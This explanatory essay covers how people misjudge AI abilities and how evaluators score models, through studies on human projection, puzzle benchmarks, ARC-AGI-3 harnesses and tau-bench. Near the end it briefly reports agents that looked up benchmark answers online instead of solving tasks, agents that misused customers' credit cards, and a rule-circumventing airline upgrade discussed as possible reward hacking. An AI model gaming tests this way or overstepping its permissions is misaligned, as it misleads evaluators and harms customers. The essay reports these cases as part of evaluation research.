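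That experiment tested the search for confirming evidence, not social projection, and the students were not forecasting anybody's behaviour. The best evidence on real forecasts comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, in which Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) gave volunteers less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of untrained forecasters in each of four years. Training can evidently improve forecasts a little, but nobody has isolated the effect of teaching people to project less.

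### Grading answers better than one's own

An evaluator who knows an agent's aim must still be able to recognise good work. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed that people who are bad at something often lack the knowledge to notice that they are bad at it, because judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. In their third study, students took a 20-question grammar test. On average, those in the lowest-scoring quarter did better than about 10 percent of the other students but thought they had done better than about 61 percent.

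A few weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter returned to grade five tests by other students. Kruger and Dunning had picked these tests to represent the whole range of scores, and told the graders so. The correlation between the grades and the true scores was 0.66 for the top group and 0.37 for the bottom group. Both groups then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated their rank. The bottom group's estimate rose from the 61st percentile to the 65th, a change small enough to be due to chance. The top group's estimate rose from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to its true position at the 89th. The strong students had apparently assumed that others did as well as they did, and corrected this when they saw the others' work.

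The weak students' failure makes sense if graders use their own answers as the key. Suppose that everyone takes a true-or-false test, that people's errors are independent, and that graders mark an answer correct when it matches their own. The formula that Guid and Bratko used for chess engines then gives these average marks:

| Grader's own accuracy | Mark given to a peer who is 95% right | Mark given to a peer who is 55% right |
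|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 54% |
| 75% | 73% | 53% |
| 60% | 59% | 51% |

The weakest grader scores two people only eight points apart when their true scores differ by 40. Marked with the same answer key, this grader's own test scores 100 percent. Seeing better work therefore gives weak graders no reason to doubt their own ability, and may even reassure them.

### What the statistical criticisms leave standing

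Kruger and Dunning's best-known result is that the worst performers overestimate themselves the most, while the best slightly underestimate themselves. Much of this pattern can arise even if the unskilled are no worse than others at judging their own performance. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses around the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, then overestimates itself by about 52 points, and the top quarter underestimates itself by about 22.

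Krueger and Mueller (2002) made this argument soon after the original paper, attributing the pattern to regression to the mean, which appears whenever two measures are imperfectly related, combined with people's general tendency to think themselves above average. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found that on difficult tasks, where people rate themselves lower, the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared 929 people's ratings of their own intelligence with their scores on a reasoning test. If low scorers had unusually poor insight, their ratings should have been more scattered than high scorers' ratings, but they were not.

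The criticisms may be overstated. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with thousands of participants and compared statistical models of the results. In the best model, low performers were still worse at telling whether each of their answers was right. Low performers probably do have less insight, but the difference is much smaller than it appears in the famous graph.

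These disputes concern how people judge themselves. The grading result compares the marks students gave with other students' true scores, so errors in estimating one's own rank cannot produce it. However, the result comes from 36 people and one subject, and even the weak graders' marks were somewhat related to the true scores. The mechanism is also almost unavoidable on a grammar test, because a grader who does not know a rule cannot tell whether someone else has followed it.

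Dunning's later work with colleagues turned to how people judge others. In *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), he argues that people recognise peers who know less than they do more easily than peers who know more. He named this problem the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The table of marks shows how it can arise. All three graders rate the weak peer within four points of the true mark, but the weakest grader rates the strong peer 36 points too low.

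Evaluators can also misjudge skill by misjudging how hard the task was. *Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011), a chapter written for a report on intelligence analysis, describes an experiment with anagrams such as FSCAR (scarf). People who solved the anagrams unaided judged fairly well how hard others would find them. Participants who had earlier seen the answers in a list of words, often without remembering it, solved the anagrams faster. They relied on their own speed to predict how hard others would find them, and predicted badly. Another group saw each anagram next to its answer. They knew they couldn't rely on their own experience, so they thought about what makes an anagram hard and made good predictions.

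## Experiments on how people judge AI systems

A maths teacher can learn a lot about a pupil from a single answer, because pupils who solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones too. If a pupil gets a simple subtraction wrong, the teacher will doubt they can do algebra. People often reason the same way about AI systems, whose successes and failures can follow a different pattern.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. In the model, an observer assumes that an agent has a single level of ability, θ, in a subject such as maths, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success rises with θ and falls with δ. Failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability because almost everyone solves it, and solving a hard task is strong evidence of high ability because weak agents rarely do. Examiners use models of this kind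 to score standardised tests.

The model misleads when the observer takes the difficulties from human experience:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of human projection. At 1, the observer assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for an AI system as for people.

Suppose a strong pupil solves 98 percent of easy problems and 70 percent of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80 percent and 20 percent. A strong program solves 90 percent of problems and a weak one 60 percent, regardless of how hard people find the problems. An observer who thinks strong and weak are equally likely sees one answer, then predicts whether the same pupil or program will solve a hard problem.

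| What the observer saw | Chance that the pupil solves the hard problem | Chance that the program solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 45% | 75% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 25% | 66% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 34% | 66% |
| Success on an easy problem | 48% | 78% |
| Success on a hard problem | 59% | 78% |

When judging a program, only the result matters. An observer who judges it like a pupil will react too strongly when it fails at something easy and be too impressed when it succeeds at something hard.

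### Predictions about ChatGPT's maths

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would fail it.

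In December 2023, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving them. Their average estimate of 80 percent was nearly right, but they overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, expecting it to solve about 90 percent, and underestimated it on the hardest, expecting about 65 percent. Another 222 people estimated a randomly chosen person's chance instead, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT.

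Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one other problem and revised an estimate. A success raised their estimates more if people found that problem hard, and a failure lowered them more if people found it easy. The second effect was fairly small. A failure on one of the easiest problems lowered estimates by about five percentage points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that this reasoning is irrational. Someone who knows nothing about how a program works needs an initial assumption, and estimating one general ability takes less evidence than learning about each kind of task separately. These reasons justify a first guess better than a settled opinion. How much harm the guess does depends on how closely an AI system's success tracks how hard tasks are for people. That relationship may be different for the models of 2026, which are far stronger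 than ChatGPT 3.5, so evaluators have to check it again for each new model.

### Errors that no person would make

People can also misjudge a system because its mistakes look strange. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, searches a set of human-checked answers and shows the one that best matches the question. When it misunderstands, it gives a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install it and an answer about baby food brands are both useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

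Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real chatbot failures. Parents rated the failures in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding seemed much more human than the other. In the summer of 2024, they showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers, followed by either two of the more human failures or two of the less human ones. The less human failures reduced participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80 percent more than the more human failures did, and their trust by 75 percent more. Afterwards, 39 percent of the participants who saw the less human failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second had used the chatbot. This is weak evidence about actual use, because those percentages represent only about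 six and fifteen people.

The experiment shows that people react to the kind of error, but it is less clear whether that reaction is mistaken. Dewey's answers are mostly useful, so a couple of absurd ones are a poor reason to give up on it. Absurd answers could still indicate lower quality than near misses do. But a parent who asked about car seats will notice an answer about baby food at once, while they may mistake a near miss for a real answer.

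A later experiment found that people were much less sensitive to the kind of error. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success paid 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about one cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance, but they lowered people's stated expectations of AI more.

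The two findings may be compatible. Participants in the diagram experiment saw ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they had less need to guess the tool's general ability from one striking mistake. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. Their estimate is still consistent with a true effect of about three cents, the same as the effect of two extra errors, so it does not rule out human projection.

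### How one belief leads to over-use and under-use

Suppose a firm's staff solve 78 percent of its easy problems and 23 percent of its hard ones, while an AI system solves 66 percent of both. The firm should give the system only the hard problems. A manager who tries it on those will see it do far better than the staff. If the manager assumes that problems hard for people are also hard for AI, they will naturally conclude that the system is more able than the staff and give it the easy problems too. A manager who starts with the easy problems will see it do worse than the staff and stop using it altogether.

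Both managers believe that whoever is better at one kind of problem is better at both, but one uses the system too much and the other too little. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who projects completely (λ = 1) never settles on the right division of work. A manager who never tries the system can keep a low opinion of it indefinitely, because they get no evidence that could change it.

They tested this in August 2024 with the success rates given above. Participants assigned 60 maths problems, half of them easy and half hard, to either a random person or an AI system, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with a "black box" that the instructions described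 without using human terms.

With Morgan, 34 percent of participants gave the AI everything, compared with 15 percent with the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55 percent with Morgan and 73 percent with the black box. The success rates imply the following results for each choice:

| Final choice | Problems solved out of 20, on average |
|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
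| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Giving the AI everything lost only about one problem in 20, while rejecting it lost more than four. The experiment therefore mainly measured the less harmful of the two errors.

Only 117 people took part. Most of them found the best division even with Morgan, so complete projection was not the norm after 60 rounds. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people again gave everything to the black box than to Morgan, but the share of best choices did not rise. Participants in that sample seem to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the two sets as grade-school and high-school problems for the second sample. The two presentations also differed in several ways. The black box made people expect less of the AI from the start, though this did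 not fully explain the difference.

### Why a better model can do worse in use

A benchmark, or standard test, fixes its questions in advance, but users choose what to ask. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore measure a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x|f) is the share of questions of type x that people give to model f, and t is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model has more answers with t equal to 1, but it may also lead people to ask it more questions that it cannot answer.

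In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve the advanced problems may trust it with all of maths. If that user asks 100 questions of each of the three kinds, they get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A user who asks the first model only the 100 arithmetic questions gets them all right. The second model is therefore worse only if the wrong answers do enough harm to outweigh the 100 extra right ones.

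To learn how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not change it. They revised more readily after wrong answers than after right ones. Some of their generalisations were reasonable but false. For example, Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered a puzzle about where football players ended up after swapping positions. Participants then expected it to solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed.

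Vafa and colleagues compared such expectations with the answers of eight models. When they counted right and wrong answers equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. But when they weighted wrong answers as heavily as a user who demands 99 percent confidence would, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the small model Alpaca.

This gap is narrow. Because the penalty is so heavy, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust a model on the questions it gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. GPT-4's errors were slightly harder for people to anticipate, but a model that makes fewer errors may still be safer to use. The comparison also relied on a program trained on the survey to estimate what people would believe.

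Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. As the AI improves, the worker should put less effort into each project and take on more of them. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort per project too far, so over some range an improvement in the AI reduces total output. A worker who underrates it puts too much effort into each project, so output still grows, but more slowly. Overrating the AI is the more harmful error in this model, whereas rejecting it did more harm in the maths experiment. Which error is worse evidently depends on how good the alternatives are and how much harm a mistake does.

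### Predicting what an AI system would choose

The right amount of risk to take depends on what a person wants, so it has no single correct answer as a maths problem does. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine economic choices. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each accurate prediction. The researchers judged accuracy against the choices of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The table shows four of the problems.

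| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days that is worth more than 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |

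The predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues describe them with two parameters:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

The parameter r measures how fully people anticipate the difference between the AI and the average person, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The parameter ρ measures self-projection, from 0 for someone who ignores their own choice to 1 for someone who shifts their prediction by the full difference between their own choice and the average. Correct beliefs require r to be 1 and ρ to be 0.

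For the gift to a stranger, r was 0.20 and ρ was 0.35. Someone who would give nothing would therefore predict that the AI gives about 22 tokens, and someone who would give 50 would predict about 40. The second prediction is closer to the 49 tokens GPT-4o gave, but only because GPT-4o also happened to give a lot.

Across the nine problems, estimates of r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and estimates of ρ from 0.15 to 0.49. GPT-4o bet less than people did, but they predicted that it would bet more. Because the method cannot give a negative r, it makes these predictions look better than they were. People's gifts also predicted their expectations in a similar problem that they had not faced themselves, so the self-projection was not just repetition of earlier answers. A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices and relied on their own choices to a similar degree.

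Some self-projection is reasonable for someone who expects an AI to imitate people and knows only one person's preferences. But it can lead users to delegate decisions they should keep. He and colleagues show that users can even end up worse off when an AI's choices move closer to what they want. Suppose a user can make a rough decision with an expected loss of 1, or delegate it to an AI whose loss is the square of the distance between its choice and the ideal one. When r is 0.5, the user sees only half of that distance.

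If the AI is 2.1 units away, the user expects a loss of 1.05², or 1.10, and keeps the decision. An update then brings the AI to 1.9 units away. The user now expects a loss of 0.95², or 0.90, and hands the decision over, but the actual loss is 1.9², or 3.61. A user with correct beliefs would have kept the decision both times.

### Why experience may not help

He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI projected themselves onto it less or predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. Ordinary use probably gives little relevant feedback, since someone who asks a chatbot to edit letters never learns how it would divide money with a stranger. The experiment gave no feedback either. Experience was also hard to measure, because the study relied on a survey, in which participants reported using AI about two days a week.

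Users who do get feedback see how a task went with AI, but not how it would have gone without it. This may explain why people overestimated how much time a chatbot would save them in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with 2,691 participants. The tasks were short, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People predicted that the chatbot would save them 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved about 8. They estimated well how long the tasks would take without the chatbot, but they expected tasks with it to take 43 seconds. Those tasks took 86 seconds, largely because writing the prompt was slow. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot made people ten seconds slower.

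Yu and colleagues then had some people do two tasks with the chatbot and others do them alone. Those who had used the chatbot chose it for 44.5 percent of the next tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone. They were also more likely to believe that the chatbot saved time on tasks where it did not. These results concern speed, not accuracy, and they depend on the tasks being so short, because the time spent typing hardly matters when an AI agent can work for hours from one instruction.

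People learn from seeing whether an AI system succeeds, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on grammar, travel plans and questions about pictures with a simulated AI that had a fixed accuracy for each kind of task. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

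Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier answers. If only five of the next ten answers are right, their estimate should fall to 65 percent. If they update half as much as they should, it falls only to 72.5 percent. Bids in the diagram experiment also changed slowly. A risk-neutral bidder who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The actual bids fell only from 27 to 21 cents. However, participants had to write the prompts for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

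Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. If their estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would start afresh with each task. That is too strict if systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others, but a user who has seen an AI correct grammar well has little evidence about its travel advice. Whether participants accepted the AI's output depended more on their beliefs about its accuracy than on their confidence in their own ability.

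The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, and most judged individual answers within minutes. People who test AI systems for a living may have learned not to expect AI to succeed and fail on the same tasks as people, though experience did not help the game theorists who predicted conflicts. Most of the experiments told participants whether the AI had succeeded, but someone who watches an agent rewrite a large program for several hours often has to judge its steps before knowing the result. The work includes many easy steps as well as hard ones, and human projection would lead the observer to give too much weight to a mistake on an easy one. Experiments with chatbots cannot show how often this happens.

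### Over-use without misjudgement

People may also rely on an AI system that they know to be worse than themselves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a worker who can do a task, leave it to an AI, or leave it to the AI and check the result. In one illustration, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer.

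Suppose the worker values the effort saved by not doing the task at 3 units. Leaving it to the AI without checking reduces the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 units as a result, so delegating is still worthwhile for them. The employer loses 2.6 units and, in this illustration, values the saved effort at only 0.9, so it would prefer the worker to do the task. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in how well workers spot the AI's errors can determine whether they do the task themselves, check the AI's work or simply accept it.

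Staff may accept poor AI output because they overrate the AI, or they may know exactly how good it is and care less about mistakes than their employer does. To find out which, someone has to ask them how often they expect the AI to be right, as well as observe when they use it.

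## Scores, logs and checked proofs in AI evaluation

Professional evaluators of AI systems rely less on impressions than the participants in these experiments did. They give a system hundreds of tasks, let a program mark the results and report a score. But they still have to decide what each failure or success means. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes they can make. Auxiliary oversight is taking every failure as proof that a model lacks the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is denying that a successful model is competent because its method differs from the human one. Both mistakes lead evaluators to underestimate models. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers make them while trying to avoid overestimating models, since they have learned to distrust a model's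 successes but rarely distrust its failures in the same way.

### Failures with other causes

A test can require a skill it is not meant to measure. In a 2024 study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Hu and Frank tested whether language models could tell that "every child has studied" is correct English and "every child have studied" is not. They asked a model which of the two sentences was better, and also compared the probabilities it assigned to them. Models often did better on the second measure, which does not require them to answer a question about grammar.

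Comparisons between language models and people are misleading when the two are tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

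A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the user chooses before it answers. In one question, someone put glow sticks in mason jars but had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. An evaluator who had tested it with only a few rounds would have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

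The last kind of auxiliary factor is inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised the sums it saw in training and then developed a general method. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers interfered with its results on new sums until further training removed them.

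Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question, but evaluators cannot always tell which demands qualify. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet. Researchers can still disagree about whether such counting is part of analogical reasoning, but evaluators can at least give the model a tool for counting and see whether the gap closes.

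### Competence by another method

Neural networks trained on modular addition can find a general method that does not look human. Roughly, they convert each number into an angle and add by rotating, which is not how people are taught to add. Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence should be judged by how general a method is. A model with a general procedure is therefore competent at addition, however strange the procedure, but a model that looks up memorised sums in a table is not, because it fails on any sum missing from the table.

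They consider the objection that human thought is the only reasonable standard, since people are the only certain example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They accept human thought as a starting point, but argue that evaluators are mistaken to build human details into the definition of an ability, because then no experiment could show that a machine has it.

An unfamiliar method may fail in unfamiliar places, so evaluators still have reason to distrust it and to test it on a wider range of cases. The model trained on taxi rides predicted turns almost perfectly until a route included a detour, and KataGo played at a superhuman level until an opponent built a ring. Examining a model's internal workings can also help, though Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a pattern inside a network that has little effect on its behavior.

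### Apple's puzzles

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate auxiliary factors from a lack of ability. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They tested the models on puzzles that could be made larger step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but almost never succeeded with about ten discs. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Putting a correct procedure in the prompt barely helped.

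Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made two main objections. The first was that the models had to list every move, and the list for a large tower is longer than any answer a model can give. The second was that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle were impossible, so any answer to them counted as a failure. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under a rule about who may be left with whom, and there is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that had got out of hand and said that some of its calculations were wrong, but the objection about the river-crossing puzzle is correct.

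The objection about length is only partly right. A tower of N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves. The table is for a hypothetical model that writes each move in ten tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) and gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance that the whole list is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
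| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

The Apple team allowed about 64,000 tokens, so the limit would explain failures at 15 discs but not at ten. The last column suggests another explanation. The team counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the tower reached its goal, so even a tiny error rate makes success very unlikely as the number of moves grows. At 99 percent accuracy per move, a model would complete eight discs about 8 percent of the time and ten discs almost never. The score can therefore drop suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. But making an error once in a hundred moves is still a weakness, and a person with pen and paper could avoid such errors by checking each move.

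*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles. The researchers removed the problem of length by letting models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. On river crossings that have a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The Apple team's results for large river crossings therefore don't measure the models' ability. Their tower results partly hold, as does one of their smaller findings, that a model which could manage 31 moves in the tower failed a solvable river crossing of 11 moves.

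Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they wrote correct ones. This shows that they knew the procedure, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out by hand, which is what the Apple team had tested. The program is enough to show that an AI system with access to a computer can solve the puzzle. The models in this dispute are now far out of date, but evaluators still have to decide whether a test should measure what a model can work out by hand or what it can solve with a computer.

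### One model, two scores

The software around a model can handicap it in ways that are easy to overlook. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher for using fewer moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 13.3 percent on the public games.

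OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its staff looked into this. In the records of play, the model thought for a long time about each move and made little progress, and it did not look very bright to them either. Then they noticed that the harness, the software that connects a model to its task, deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

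OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which built the test, later found an even larger gap. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's September 2026 results for a newer model on games that are not public. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In what ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, the model keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software summarises long records.

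| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

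With the adapter, the amount of thinking makes almost no difference to how well the model does. An evaluator who used only the standard setup would conclude that the model's ability depends heavily on how long it thinks. Even in that setup, the model did worse with low effort than with none. Every lower effort setting also cost more than the maximum.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent with the adapter. The setup also affected comparisons between companies. In the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon was 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in that setup, but less than three points behind when both used adapters.

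OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the September model, reported a score of 99.9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the model scored 62.7 percent in the benchmark's own software. It is fair to object to publishing only the higher score, but the headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had also kept its reasoning and received summaries, but scored only 38.3 percent. The games were different, but the gap is so large that most of it probably came from the newer model.

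ARC Prize treats the two setups as measuring different things. The standard setup compares models under the same simple conditions, and the foundation thinks a truly general AI should succeed under them. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

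The adapter seems to make the comparison with people fairer in one respect, since the human testers remembered their reasoning between moves. Other additions favour the model. In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and programs that tracked enemy patrols. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no such tools, so this result reflects the combined performance of the model and its tools.

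A good setup can also make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a compressed open-source model that ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about each game and saved the confirmed rules in files. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition, though on different games from those GPT-6.2 Astra played. An evaluator who tested the open-source model without this software could have badly underestimated what its users could do with it.

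### When the marking scheme is wrong

Even in a fair setup, a marking program can reject a good answer because nobody expected it. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described an example from τ2-bench, in which a model plays an airline's customer service agent. A customer wanted to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline does not allow this, so the benchmark's correct answer was to refuse. But the rules let basic economy customers upgrade to a higher cabin, where tickets could be changed. The model upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

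Anthropic called the solution insightful and legitimate while advertising its model. The wording of the rules supports this, and the customer would have paid for the upgrade. A real airline might still object that it never meant to offer a way round its ban on changing cheap tickets. Anthropic also says that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its designers did not want. Whether or not the solution was legitimate, a model that finds it has understood the rules very well, so the failure is poor evidence of low ability.

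An earlier version of the same benchmark, tau-bench, had the opposite problem: its scores could be too generous. Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The benchmark mainly checks whether the airline's database ends up as the designers expected, and when the agent should refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged. By that check, an agent that ignored the distressed customer would have passed the task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed.

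Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing make other agents' scores hard to interpret. Of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, 19 (38 percent) reward inaction, and the other 31 require the agent to do something. Suppose an agent passes 25 tasks, for a score of 50 percent. If it passed all 19 tasks that reward inaction, it solved only six of the other 31, or 19 percent. If it failed all 19 because it tried too hard to help, it solved 25 of the other 31, or 81 percent.

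### What logs add

Evaluators can learn how an agent got its score by reading its logs, which record what it wrote and did at each step. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 tests of nine models on nine benchmarks and examined the logs with the help of AI. Some agents had searched for the benchmark itself on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data, instead of solving the task. If such an agent passes, its score shows that it can find answers online but is little evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure. Other agents misused credit cards when booking flights, which would matter to a customer even if the booking was correct.

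The logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 60 years to read them, so evaluators increasingly leave the reading to other AI systems. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews this practice. In one study of 55 programming tasks, an AI judge that could inspect every step disagreed with the majority of human judges 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a judge that saw only the final result.

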